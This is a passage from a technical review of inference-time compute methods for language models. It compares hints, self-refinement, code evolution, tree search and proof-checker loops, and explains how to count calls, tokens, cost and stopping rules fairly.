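Generating the hints adds less than 0.3% to the computation for 128 attempts, but training takes a lot of computation. The larger model made 65,536 attempts in each training step, with 64 problems, eight lists per problem, and 128 attempts per list. Over 200 steps, that comes to about 13 million attempts, each of which needed a verdict. That many attempts would be enough for 128 attempts without hints at each of about 102,000 problems.

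Whether this saves compute overall depends on how many plain attempts it would take to match the hints. Labiad and colleagues do not report that number, but coverage without hints was still rising quickly, from 11.4% with 64 attempts to 19.0% with 128. If 512 plain attempts were enough to reach 39.2%, the hints would save 384 attempts per problem, which would offset the training after about 34,000 equally hard problems.

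The small model can instead be trained to solve the problems itself. With the same training problems and judge, the 7B model reached 24.7% coverage over 128 attempts, well below the 39.2% for the solver with trained hints. But it was right on 16.3% of single attempts, compared with 2.2% for the hinted solver. The directly trained model would be the better choice for a user who can make only a few attempts or can't check them, and each attempt would also take less compute.

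### Evidence outside mathematics

Mathematics suits this method because many problems can be solved with a named theorem or standard technique that can be stated in a sentence. On CommonSenseQA, which tests everyday reasoning, Handa and colleagues found that hints lowered coverage from 98.94% to 95.66%. They suggest that useful concepts are harder to define for such questions, although the baseline also left almost no room for improvement.

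Programming looks more promising. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) describes a method in which a model writes observations about a problem, combines them into plans and turns the plans into code. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the method reached 77.0% coverage over 200 attempts at competitive programming problems, compared with 60.6% for repeated sampling. Those problems come with tests, so gains in coverage could improve accuracy more than they would on most mathematics questions.

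## Building on earlier attempts instead of starting afresh

A hint changes where an attempt starts, but the model still makes each attempt without seeing the earlier ones. Other methods put earlier attempts into the prompt. In Self-Refine, a model writes an answer, then criticises and rewrites it, usually several times. In Reflexion, the model judges its own answer. If it thinks the answer is wrong, it writes a note about the mistake and tries again with the note in the prompt. In code evolution, a model gets some programs from earlier rounds and tries to write a better one.

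The criticism can come from outside or from the model. A test suite, a proof checker or a measured score adds information the model didn't have when it wrote the answer. The model's own criticism adds no new facts, but it can still help if a mistake is easier to spot than to avoid.

### Revising without outside feedback

Revision can fix wrong answers, but it can also make right answers wrong. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, and a round of revision fixes 20% of the wrong answers but changes 10% of the right ones to wrong. The model gains six right answers and loses seven, so its score falls to 69. If the program uses the answer key to revise only the wrong answers, the model loses none and its score rises to 76. This is called oracle stopping, and it isn't possible in real use. According to *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026), Huang and colleagues found in 2024 that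 oracle stopping accounted for many reported gains from self-correction.

Mirzaei compared seven methods with repeated sampling, never showing them the correct answers. The models were Qwen2.5 versions with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and the questions were 150 each from GSM8K and MATH-500. Two of the methods, a single chain of thought and a version that plans first, use one call. The others were:

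- Self-Refine with three rounds of criticism, which takes seven calls
- Reflexion, which takes between one and ten
- a version of Reflexion that always retries three times, which takes seven
- best-of-eight with the model choosing its favourite, which takes nine
- a debate among three copies of the model, which takes nine

The baseline was a vote among independent attempts that used the same number of generated tokens as the method under test. The 7B model ran only four of the methods, which makes 36 comparisons in all. Its results on MATH-500 were:

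| Method | Tokens per question | Accuracy | Vote with the same tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chain of thought | 543 | 66.7% | 67.9% |
| Self-Refine | 2,627 | 66.7% | 73.0% |
| Reflexion, always retrying | 3,206 | 63.3% | 73.5% |
| Model's choice among eight | 4,335 | 71.3% | 73.7% |

No method was reliably better than the vote in any of the 36 comparisons. In ten comparisons, all of which had the model inspect its own output, the method was reliably worse, after correcting for the number of methods tested on each model and benchmark. A stricter correction across all 36 comparisons leaves only two reliably worse results, but Self-Refine, forced Reflexion and self-chosen answers did worse than the vote in all 18 of their comparisons.

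In five of the six combinations of model and benchmark, Self-Refine had exactly the same accuracy as a single chain of thought, after generating about five or six times as much text. The rewrites must have left nearly all the answers unchanged or broken as many as they fixed. Self-Refine therefore lost mainly because voting would have used the same tokens more effectively.

Ordinary Reflexion looked better on the smallest model only because it never retried. The 1.5B model marked its first answer correct on every question, so each run was one chain of thought followed by a short verdict. The 3B model retried on 23% of the GSM8K questions and 69% of the MATH-500 questions.

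### Counting answers against choosing one

Best-of-eight allows a cleaner test, because a program can take a vote among the same eight attempts that the model chooses from:

| Model and benchmark | Model chooses | Program counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 71.3% | 79.3% |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 46.7% | 58.0% |
| 3B, GSM8K | 84.0% | 89.3% |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 52.0% | 69.3% |
| 7B, GSM8K | 90.7% | 92.7% |
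| 7B, MATH-500 | 71.3% | 72.7% |

Counting votes was more accurate than letting the model choose an answer in every comparison, although the differences at 7B are too small to distinguish from chance. The smallest model chose the first attempt in the list about three-quarters of the time. The 7B model did better mostly because it agreed with the vote more often. It disagreed with the vote on 24 MATH-500 questions, and where exactly one of the two was right, the model was right only a third of the time.

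A much larger model may do better, as Gemini 1.5 Pro did when it judged every solution many times. Mirzaei asked for a single choice from models with no training as judges.

With 150 questions, the experiment can typically detect differences of five or six points, so it could also miss a smaller benefit. It cut every reply off at 1,024 tokens, which hurts a single long answer more than a vote that needs only some attempts to finish. When Mirzaei kept only the 109 MATH-500 questions that every method had answered, the 7B model's own choice went from 2.4 points below the baseline to 2.7 points above it. Those questions are easier than average, so neither figure is clearly the right one. Voting also requires answers that can match exactly, so it can't provide a baseline for essays or summaries, where self-criticism may be more useful.

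### Evolving programs with a measured score

Code evolution suits problems where a program can measure how good an answer is. Users of AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system, supply a problem description, a simple starting program and a scoring function that the system can't change, according to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026). Language models propose changes to the program, the scoring function measures the results, and good programs go into later prompts. The evolving program can itself be a search procedure that takes the best construction so far and tries to improve it. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports that this helps most on harder problems, where a single search procedure may not find a good solution.

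Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested how much the evolutionary machinery contributes on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. The goal in each is to find a construction that gives the best possible number. AlphaEvolve is not public, so they ran ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system of the same kind, with a budget of $20 per problem. They compared it with two simple methods that had the same budget and used the same family of Gemini 2.5 models. Independent sampling writes programs separately and keeps the best. Sequential conditioned sampling writes 20 programs, then 20 more with three earlier programs and their scores in each prompt. After ten such rounds it starts again. The earlier programs are chosen at random from all those that ran without errors, regardless of score.

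Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. Here are six of them:

| Problem | ShinkaEvolve | Independent | Sequential | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing 26 circles in a square (higher is better) | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63586 |
| Heilbronn triangles (higher) | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 | 0.0365 |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher) | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 | 1.1584 |
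| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 | 0.8962 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions (higher) | 402 | 438 | 438 | 593 |

All three methods tied on two of the nine problems. On the other seven, independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two and lost on five, while sequential sampling beat it on four and lost on three. Across all nine, sequential sampling beat independent sampling on four, lost on two and tied on three. Seeing earlier programs therefore seems to help somewhat, and elaborate rules for choosing them seem to add little at this budget. But ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, and its results vary between runs.

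On the circle-packing problem, ShinkaEvolve's usual prompt contains expert advice, such as placing larger circles near the centre. ShinkaEvolve reached its best result in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one of three with a plain prompt. The same advice made both simple methods worse, perhaps because its author wrote it to prevent mistakes specific to ShinkaEvolve. Comparing a system that has a carefully tuned prompt with one that does not can therefore make the wrong system look better.

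Changing the problem's formulation had an even larger effect. The uncertainty inequality concerns how soon a function and its Fourier transform can both stop being negative, and each function that the search tries gives an upper limit on a constant. The original formulation builds the function from the first four terms of a series, and with it AlphaEvolve and all the methods that Gideoni and colleagues tested lowered the known limit from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then changed the formulation themselves, allowing eight terms and rescaling them to avoid numerical errors. All three of their methods then reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large as the one from search alone.

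AlphaEvolve stayed far ahead of the $20 searches on the kissing number, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one. In 11 dimensions, the best known arrangement had 592 spheres, and AlphaEvolve found one with 593. None of the $20 searches came within 150 spheres of either. AlphaEvolve's budget is unknown but probably much larger, and it had more expert knowledge to work with, so the gap could come from the search method, the budget or the starting point. Sequential sampling only tied with independent sampling, although it should have had an advantage, since models tend to build an arrangement from scratch and this problem rewards improving an existing one.

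Feedback from running the code mattered more in machine learning competitions. First drafts almost never ran without errors, so Gideoni and colleagues had to add program repair to both simple methods. Sequential sampling then matched or beat AIDE, a system built for such competitions, on six of ten tasks, while independent sampling did so on two.

A noisy score can also mislead a search. In another test, the searches designed workflows of model calls for competition mathematics and scored each workflow on 90 question attempts. The accuracy of the chosen workflows fell by more than 10 points on new questions, partly because the searches had selected for luck. The accuracy of a simple vote fell by about 5 points, and the vote beat all of the chosen workflows.

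### Choosing between a new attempt and a revision

With a fixed number of calls, a program has to decide how many to spend on new answers and how many on improving old ones. AB-MCTS (adaptive branching Monte Carlo tree search), which Inoue, Misaki and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Wider or Deeper?* at NeurIPS, makes this decision before every call. Every node in its tree is a complete answer with a score, unlike the unfinished solutions in the tree searches described earlier. The procedure works like this:

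1. Starting at the question, predict the score of the next answer for each option: writing a new answer here, or continuing in the branch below an existing one.
2. Draw one random value from each prediction and take the option with the highest value.
3. If that option is an existing answer, move to it and repeat the first two steps. There, "a new answer" means a new revision of that answer.
4. Otherwise, have the model write the new answer, score it and update the predictions.

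Thompson sampling gives uncertain options a chance by drawing a random value from each option's predicted scores. Suppose revisions of the best program tend to pass about 60% of the tests, with a standard deviation of 10 points, while a fresh program would pass about 40%, with a standard deviation of 30. If both predictions follow a normal distribution, the fresh program gets the higher draw about 26% of the time. That share falls if revisions keep scoring well and rises if they keep scoring badly.

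The main experiments gave each method 128 calls per problem. On programming problems, the public tests guided the search and hidden tests decided whether the final program was correct. ARC-AGI asks for a program that captures the rule behind a few example grids, and the score was the share of examples that the program reproduced. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, with the version called AB-MCTS-M:

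| Benchmark and model | Repeated sampling | Standard tree search | AB-MCTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o | 37.8 | 36.7 | 38.9 |
| LiveCodeBench, DeepSeek-V3 | 40.7 | 43.2 | 43.0 |
| CodeContest, GPT-4o | 37.9 | 37.5 | 40.6 |
| CodeContest, DeepSeek-V3 | 43.2 | 43.8 | 44.6 |
| ARC-AGI, GPT-4o | 15.0 | 9.0 | 12.3 |
| ARC-AGI, DeepSeek-V3 | 18.6 | 14.0 | 16.0 |

AB-MCTS scored 1.1 to 2.7 points higher than repeated sampling on programming and lower by about the same amount on ARC-AGI. When Inoue and colleagues extended the DeepSeek-V3 test on ARC-AGI to 512 calls, repeated sampling began to level off and AB-MCTS overtook it. On three machine learning competitions, with one run each, AB-MCTS clearly beat repeated sampling in one, did slightly better in another and tied in the third.

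Always revising was the worst policy on average, even though it used the same outside scores. With GPT-4o it solved 30.1% of the CodeContest problems and 8.7% of the ARC-AGI problems, well below repeated sampling on both. Even when a reliable score shows that an answer is bad, the model may be unable to repair it. The ARC-AGI score is also coarse. A program with one small mistake can fail every example, just like a program based on the wrong idea, so the score often doesn't help in choosing which one to revise.

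These gains are modest and were measured on models released in 2024. Comparing methods at equal numbers of calls also slightly favours AB-MCTS, because its revision calls have longer prompts that include the old answer and its feedback.

### Long attempts with a proof checker

Proof checkers give much more detailed feedback. In Lean, a language for formal mathematics, a compiler checks every step of a proof, reports errors and lists what remains to be proved. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) uses this feedback in a loop. The model edits a proof file and gets the compiler's response after each edit. If the finished proof fails a final check, a model call summarises the verified progress and the lessons from failed ideas, and the model continues from the same file. This is close to Reflexion, except that Lean checks whether the proof is right.

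One such attempt per problem with the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 598 of 672 university competition problems, at an estimated $1.08 per problem. Goedel-Architect, which assigns the parts of a proof to separate agents, solved 597 with the same model at $1.47, counting the best of four runs. On five open problems posed by Paul Erdős, extending one h1 attempt could cost less than starting several. Some successful attempts took up to 1,123 rounds of reflection.

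Part of h1's advantage comes from its efficient connection to Lean, which Moalla and colleagues found had a large effect on both cost and success. The comparison of longer h1 attempts with repeated ones avoids this confound, but it covers only five research problems.

*ProofEvolve* (2026) reports that an evolutionary search using Claude Opus 4.8 and a proof checker solved 71.2% of a set of competition problems, while 16 independent attempts by the same model without feedback solved none. The search probably used far more computation than the 16 attempts, so the comparison doesn't match the two methods on computation.

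Evolutionary search may matter less than the checker here too. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) ran an evolutionary system on 353 open Erdős problems, and it solved nine. Lean either accepts or rejects a whole proof, so the system ranked unfinished proofs by another model's ratings. On the nine solved problems, they later tried a basic version in which several agents worked separately with Lean's feedback. It also solved all nine, but cost more on the hardest. Because the test included only problems the evolutionary system had already solved, it could not reveal any that only the basic version can solve.

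### When failed attempts are worth keeping in view

Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026), in *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, offer a theory of why revision sometimes beats fresh attempts by a huge margin and sometimes doesn't help at all. A model makes one attempt after another with all the failures still in its context. After each failure, it reflects and flags one step as wrong. The theory makes these assumptions:

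- At every point on a correct path, the model has at least a probability γ of taking a right next step.
- Once a mistake has appeared in m failed attempts, reflection on another attempt with that mistake has at least a probability q of flagging it as the earliest error.
- Each flag divides the step's weight by a fixed factor, e^η, relative to its alternatives.
- A new attempt can continue from part of an old one, but never from a part that includes a flagged step.

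If a problem has depth d and at most W possible next steps at each point, the search finds a right solution with probability at least 1 − δ. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the number of attempts it needs is at most:

d × W × m + (d × W / (q × η)) × ln(1/γ) + (1/q²) × ln(1/δ)

The first term covers the failures the model must see before it can recognise each mistake, and the second covers the flags needed to suppress the wrong steps. The third allows for bad luck in the reflections. Depth d appears only as a multiplier, whereas the number of attempts needed when starting afresh grows exponentially with d. Reflection serves the same purpose as the step check in the earlier formulas, but it happens after the attempt.

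Suppose the right step has a probability of 0.1%, three wrong steps share the rest equally, and each flag on a step divides its weight by nine. Four flags on each wrong step, or 12 in all, raise the right step's probability to about 87%. Without flags, it would take 1,000 fresh attempts on average to find the right step. For three such steps in a row, it would take a billion, while 36 well-placed flags would give each new attempt a 65% chance of getting all three right. The advantage at a single step is much smaller when there are many wrong choices. With 1,000 equally likely options, the model would have to rule out about 500 on average, even if one flag were enough to eliminate each.

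Reflection must flag errors early in the solution, because flagging a wrong first step rules out everything built on it, while flagging a late step rules out only the few continuations that follow. Wolf and colleagues prove that, for a solution of depth d, if reflection flags only steps in the second half until it has eliminated all the wrong ones there, the chance of a right first step can stay unchanged for 2^(d/2) attempts, or about a million when d is 40. Short delays do less harm. If reflection can be up to two steps late and there are three options at each point, the main term of the bound grows 13-fold (1 + 3 + 9).

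This could explain some of the differences between the experiments. Lean reports the exact place where a proof breaks, while a general comment that an answer looks wrong gives the model nothing specific to avoid. But Lean can't detect that a plan is hopeless if each step is valid. When Tsoukalas and colleagues examined failed searches, they found that the agent had often moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the goal. Lean then points to the lemma, although the mistake was the plan that led to it.

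Two of the theory's conditions are hard to meet. First, the process needs a way to tell right solutions from wrong ones, because it stops at a right solution and reflects only on wrong ones. The 1.5B model in Mirzaei's test couldn't do this, so it never retried. Second, a mistake must become less likely once it is flagged, but Sinha and colleagues found that models made more mistakes after seeing earlier ones, unless they reasoned before answering.

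### What a long-reasoning model does in one call

The theory also applies to the search that a reasoning model can do within a single call. When the model detects a problem, it writes something like "wait" and returns to an earlier point, with the failed work still in its context.

Wolf and colleagues looked for this process in the reasoning of a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-2.5-1.5B, on AIME 2025 problems. They cut the reasoning off about every thousand tokens and made the model answer immediately, 100 times at each cut. In chains that ended with the right answer, the success rate generally rose in several stages, with some reversals. In the other chains, it stayed low and fluctuated. Most self-corrections barely changed the success rate, some reduced it, and a few raised it a lot. These curves are consistent with the theory but don't prove it, because ordinary progress through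 the solution could also raise the success rate.

Training probably explains why this works better than asking an ordinary model to criticise itself. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers rewards the whole chain of reasoning when its answer is correct, including any useful corrections in it. In a simplified version of such training, Wolf and colleagues show that the best way to use past reflections is to divide the weight of each flagged step by a constant factor, which is what their theory assumes. If a flag is right 90% of the time, the factor is nine. The Qwen2.5 models that Mirzaei tested were ordinary instruction-following models without this long-reasoning training.

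Even trained models often loop back to ideas they have already rejected. Wolf and colleagues found such loops in 48% of the 1.5B model's failed chains on AIME 2025, 38% of a 7B version's and 28% of a 14B version's. When the models always chose their most probable token, the rates rose to 83%, 52% and 44%. A looping model can use up its remaining tokens without trying anything new, whereas a separate call starts without the rejected ideas in its context.

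## How to count inference calls

A reasoning model that loops for 50,000 tokens makes one inference call, and so does a judge that writes only "yes". Counting calls treats the two as equal. Every other common unit also leaves something out, and this tends to favour one kind of method:

| Unit | What it leaves out | What it tends to favour |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | The length of each call and the size of the model | A few long calls, such as whole solutions |
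| Generated tokens | Everything the model reads | Judging and retrieval, which read a lot and write little |
| All tokens | The difference in cost between reading and writing, and any reuse of earlier work | Methods with short prompts |
| Arithmetic operations | Memory use and idle hardware | Searches that run one step at a time |
| Money | The computation behind the price | Whatever providers currently sell cheaply |
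| Elapsed time | The total amount of work | Methods whose calls can run in parallel |

The number of calls depends on a counting convention, because one request can return several answers. *Reasoning in Token Economies* (Wang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) counts every answer as a separate query, while *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts the request once. If one request returns 32 samples, the total is 32 under the first convention and 1 under the second.

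### Reading, reuse and batching

Token counts can easily omit the tokens that a model reads. In the equal-token tests of self-criticism, Mirzaei counted only the tokens that the models wrote. This understates the token use of best-of-eight when the model chooses among its own solutions, because the last call rereads all eight. That method read 1.25 to 1.42 tokens for every token it wrote, compared with 0.22 to 0.37 for a vote. When Mirzaei counted both kinds of token, the 3B model's deficit on MATH-500 grew from 14.1 points to 16.8.

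Repeated prompts can make up most of a token count. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, 32 attempts at a task used about 242,000 tokens. About 227,000 of these came from sending the same prompt of roughly 7,000 tokens for each attempt.

A server can avoid most of that work with a key-value cache, which stores the intermediate results a model computes for each token it reads. A later request that begins with exactly the same text can reuse them. With perfect reuse, the model in this test would read the prompt once and write about 16,000 tokens, bringing the total to 23,000 tokens read and written. The count of 242,000 would then overstate the work about tenfold.

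Independent sampling suits this kind of reuse because all its attempts share a prompt. The branches of a search tree also share their beginnings, and Hariri and colleagues note that software designed for trees can reuse them. But Labiad and colleagues point out that with ordinary serving software, a tree that keeps changing shape disrupts both caching and batching.

Batching means generating text for many requests at once. The hardware fetches the model's parameters from memory to generate each token, but one fetch can serve a whole batch. Forty independent attempts can run as a batch immediately. A search that waits for a score before choosing its next call has fewer calls to run at once, so it may leave hardware idle unless other users' requests use the spare capacity.

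### Why prices date quickly

Dollar cost combines tokens read, tokens written, tool use and models of different sizes into one measure, but prices change. Wang and colleagues ran the tree search for the Game of 24 on 100 puzzles. When GPT-4 both proposed and judged the moves, the run cost $159.87 and solved 76% of the puzzles. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, it cost $33.53 and solved 72%. These figures use August 2023 prices, when GPT-4 cost 15 times as much as GPT-3.5 per token read and 30 times as much per token written. With a smaller price gap, the cheaper judge would save less.

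In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The rate varies a lot between tasks. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates that the expected cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH-500 but only 3.23-fold on AIME 2024. Prices of different models can therefore fall at different rates, which may reverse the ranking of two methods that use different models. If a paper reports the token counts for each model and the date of the prices it used, readers can recalculate the cost later.

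### A ledger for one question

Suppose a user has a research question and can choose between two methods, with the same model doing all the work. The first is a search that retrieves papers before it writes:

1. It makes a plan.
2. It looks through 60 groups of paper summaries.
3. It drafts an answer from each of 20 papers.
4. It gives every draft a quick score.
5. It judges the best five more carefully and chooses one.

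The second method, independent sampling, generates 40 complete answers from the question alone and rates each one. A program then returns the highest-rated answer.

The token counts below are invented. Reading a group of summaries takes 3,000 tokens, writing a draft takes 1,000, and writing an answer without a paper takes 2,500.

| | Search: calls | Tokens read | Tokens written | Sampling: calls | Tokens read | Tokens written |
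|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 1 | 500 | 500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieval | 60 | 180,000 | 3,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Generation | 20 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 40 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Scoring | 20 | 30,000 | 500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Judging | 5 | 7,500 | 1,000 | 40 | 120,000 | 8,000 |
| Failed or discarded calls | 4 | 6,000 | 4,000 | 2 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Selection | 1 | 5,500 | 500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **111** | **259,500** | **29,500** | **82** | **141,000** | **113,000** |

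The cheaper method depends on the unit:

| Unit | Search | Sampling | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 111 | 82 | Sampling |
| Generated tokens | 29,500 | 113,000 | Search |
| All tokens | 289,000 | 254,000 | Sampling |
| Money, at $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written | $0.41 | $0.71 | Search |
| Time, at 50 written tokens per second | 105 seconds | 54 seconds | Sampling |

The search costs less money whenever a written token costs more than about 1.4 times as much as a read one. It takes longer because each of its 60 retrieval calls has to wait for the one before, while sampling can write all 40 answers at once. (The times ignore reading and failed calls.)

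The search also needs an index, whose cost belongs on a separate line because many questions can share it. If a model summarises 3,000 papers, reading 1,000 tokens and writing 100 for each, the index costs $4.50 at the same prices. This adds less than half a cent per question if 1,000 questions share the index, but 45 cents if only ten do, which raises the search to $0.86 per question and makes sampling cheaper. The search becomes cheaper than sampling after about 15 questions.

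Published totals often omit some of these lines. For example, Yang and Bing's counting rule for MOOSE-Star has no lines for scoring, judging or selection, because the known correct paper replaces those steps. Totals also commonly omit discarded calls. Chen and colleagues assembled a set of candidates from two earlier runs and at first counted only the tokens for the candidates they kept, about 232,000 per task. The two runs together used 414,000 tokens per task, or 1.74 times the budget of the sampling baseline.

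### Estimating the arithmetic

For a standard model, in which every parameter helps to process every token, a common estimate is:

operations = 2 × parameters × tokens

The factor of two covers one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and the token count includes tokens read and tokens written. If a model with 32 billion parameters did all the work in the ledger, the search would take about 18.5 quadrillion operations and sampling about 16.3 quadrillion. If a 7-billion-parameter model handled the retrieval calls instead, the search would take only about 9.3 quadrillion operations, with the same number of calls and tokens.

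Labiad and colleagues use this estimate to show that their hints are cheap to write. The model that writes them has 7.6 billion parameters, reads about 280 tokens and writes about 800. The solver has 32.5 billion parameters, reads about 240 tokens and writes about 820 per attempt. The estimates are:

- one hint call: 2 × 7.6 billion × 1,080 = 16 trillion operations
- one attempt by the solver: 2 × 32.5 billion × 1,060 = 69 trillion operations

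The hint call is therefore equivalent to about 0.24 of one attempt. It adds less than 0.3% to 128 attempts that share a prompt, whereas counting calls would give an increase of 0.8%.

Dividing the attempts among ten hints also takes slightly more computation, because the attempts no longer all share one prompt. If the solver has to process ten prompts instead of one, that adds roughly 2,200 tokens, or about 2% of the budget, which is more than the hint call uses.

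Training should be listed separately, like the index. In a typical training step of 413 seconds, the solver's attempts took about 300 seconds and judging them took about 85. Writing the hints took 18 seconds and updating the small model took about 10. Counting only the work of the model being trained would miss more than nine-tenths of the time.

The formula leaves out some of the work of handling long texts. It also counts reading and writing a token the same, although reading is usually faster because the model can process many tokens at once. In a mixture-of-experts model, only some of the parameters process each token, so the estimate should count only those. Outsiders can't use the formula for most commercial models because the companies don't publish the parameter counts.

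### Paying for tools and retrieved text

*Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines token and tool use into a single cost for agents that answer hard questions by searching the web and opening pages. The cost of a question is the price of its tokens, with a lower rate for reused text, plus $0.001 for each search or page opened.

An agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro could use each tool up to 100 times, but it averaged only 14.24 searches and 1.36 opened pages per question. The total cost per question was 9.9 cents, of which the tools accounted for about 1.6, so counting only tool calls would miss most of the cost. But the split depends on the assumed fee per tool use. At one cent per use, the tools would cost 15.6 cents, nearly twice as much as the tokens.

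The limit was also a poor measure of the resources the agent used. Raising it from 30 to 100 added only about half a search per question, but a graph of accuracy against the limit would make it look as if the agent had used more than three times the resources.

Retrieved text also uses computation after the search, because the model has to read it. *Inference Scaling for Long-Context Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) treats documents, worked examples and repeated rounds of prompting as different uses of one budget. Adding documents alone did not always help. When the budget was divided in the best way, performance rose almost linearly with computation, and the largest gain over standard retrieval was 58.9%.

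Matching budgets is harder still when one method generates single steps and the other generates complete answers, as can happen in theorem proving. Suppose a tree search samples 32 possible next steps at each of 100 positions, or 3,200 steps in all. If a proof has 50 steps, 3,200 complete attempts would contain 160,000 steps, 50 times as many for the same number of samples. The comparison of h1 with Goedel-Architect in the previous section avoids this mismatch by using estimated dollars per problem.

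### Stopping with and without the answer

Oracle stopping means checking each attempt against the answer key and stopping at the first match. Counting a run as a success because the correct answer appeared somewhere in it is another form of the same error. Oracle stopping inflated many reported gains from self-correction, and it can inflate the results of any method that makes several attempts. For example, a model with a 30% chance of success per attempt and a limit of ten attempts would succeed 97% of the time with oracle stopping, making 3.2 attempts on average.

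A user without the key gets neither benefit. The program has to make all ten attempts or stop early without confirming that any answer is correct, and then choose an answer. Oracle stopping therefore overstates a method's accuracy and understates the number of calls it would need in use. It is legitimate only when the user would have the same check, as with a formal proof or a complete set of tests.

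Wang and colleagues found that Reflexion beat an ordinary vote by a wide margin when it used the answer key to decide when to stop, but did worse than the vote when GPT-4 judged its own answers. They recommend giving the key to every method in a comparison or to none. If independent sampling gets the key, its score becomes coverage, which is much harder to beat than a vote.

Their figures also show why GPT-4's own verdicts were a poor replacement. On GSM8K, GPT-4 approved 99.2% of its right answers but rejected only 15.6% of its wrong ones, so a loop that stopped at the first approved answer would accept about 84% of the wrong answers it checked.

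Hariri and colleagues give a simple test for a stopping rule that works in practice. The decision to stop after attempt n may depend on the first n attempts, but not on any later attempt or on the answer key. Two existing methods meet this condition:

- Adaptive-Consistency stops when the leading answer is sufficiently likely to be the model's most common one.
- Early-Stopping Self-Consistency stops when every answer in a group of attempts is the same.

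Suppose the second method works in groups of five, up to 40 attempts. If the model gives one answer 95% of the time, the first five attempts agree 77% of the time, which saves the other 35. The shared answer may be wrong, but it would almost certainly win a vote among all 40 too.

A rule can also end an attempt before it is complete. DeepConf lets some attempts finish, uses them to set a confidence threshold, and then stops later attempts whose confidence falls below it. The first attempts count towards the compute used. Discarding low-confidence attempts after they finish may give a better answer, but it doesn't reduce the number of tokens generated.

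Choosing the number of attempts after seeing the results is not a usable stopping rule. If accuracy on a benchmark peaks at 12 attempts out of 40, researchers can report that peak as the result of a 12-attempt method only if they chose 12 using other questions.

Stopping early can still save a lot of money without the answer key. Liu and colleagues tested a more elaborate agent, BATS, which checks its answer against each condition in the question and stops if the answer meets them all. On a set of Chinese web-search questions, it reached about 37% accuracy for $0.23 per question, while voting among parallel runs cost more than $0.50 for similar accuracy. But the check was far from perfect. With a limit of 100 uses per tool, BATS scored 39.1% when it stopped at the first answer it had approved and 46.0% when it used the rest of its budget to try again.

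### Same budget, different prompt

A matched budget does not ensure a fair comparison, because the methods may differ in other ways. The first tests of hints, for example, used restrictive sampling settings. Prompts can have an even larger effect. When Liu and colleagues told a coding agent how many tool calls it had left, the share of SWE-bench Verified issues it solved rose from 36.8% to 55.4%. The agent made almost the same number of calls, and the cost per task rose only from 18.5 to 18.9 cents.

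Chen and colleagues checked whether a prompt could explain an apparent gain from tree search. Their tasks ask a model to plan a disaster response by connecting specialised tools, such as flood mapping and damage assessment. The model has 26 tools to choose from and must pass the right output from each step to the next. A workflow counts as correct only if it exactly matches a reference that experts have checked. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini on 183 tasks:

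| Method | Tokens per task | Tasks with a correct workflow among the candidates | Tasks with a correct workflow returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 238,000 | 139 | 121 |
| Tree search | 242,000 | 153 | 131 |
| Sampling with the tree search's prompt | 242,000 | 154 | 129 |
| Search with five kinds of step | 239,000 | 146 | 123 |

The third row shows that the prompt was enough to produce correct workflows for 14 more tasks. The first two rows alone would suggest that tree search produced this gain with about the same amount of compute.

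Chen and colleagues adapted a tree search program that can use five kinds of reasoning step, but enabled only one of them. Their version sent the same prompt 32 times for each task, and no request depended on an earlier result, so it was not really a tree search.

The fourth row is a better test of guided search, because the method could build on its earlier results. Guided search did not differ significantly from ordinary sampling there. With another model, Qwen3.5-9B, it did significantly worse. It found correct workflows for 147 tasks in each of two runs, while ordinary sampling found them for 159 and 162. The tree search's prompt gave no clear advantage with that model.

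This result shows how easy it is to credit guided search with an improvement that came from the prompt. It covers only one benchmark and two fairly small models, so it doesn't show that guided search is useless for planning.

Several less visible details also affected the results:

- With a fixed random seed, ordinary sampling produced an average of only 2.03 different replies per task. Removing the seed raised this to 3.96, and the number of tasks with a correct workflow rose from 133 to 139, although chance could explain that increase.
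- Correcting the format of the replies raised the tree search from 145 tasks to 153 but left ordinary sampling at 139.
- The service that ran GPT-4o-mini returned only one reply even when the five-step search asked for several. The search therefore branched less than its settings implied.

### Correct workflows that lost the vote

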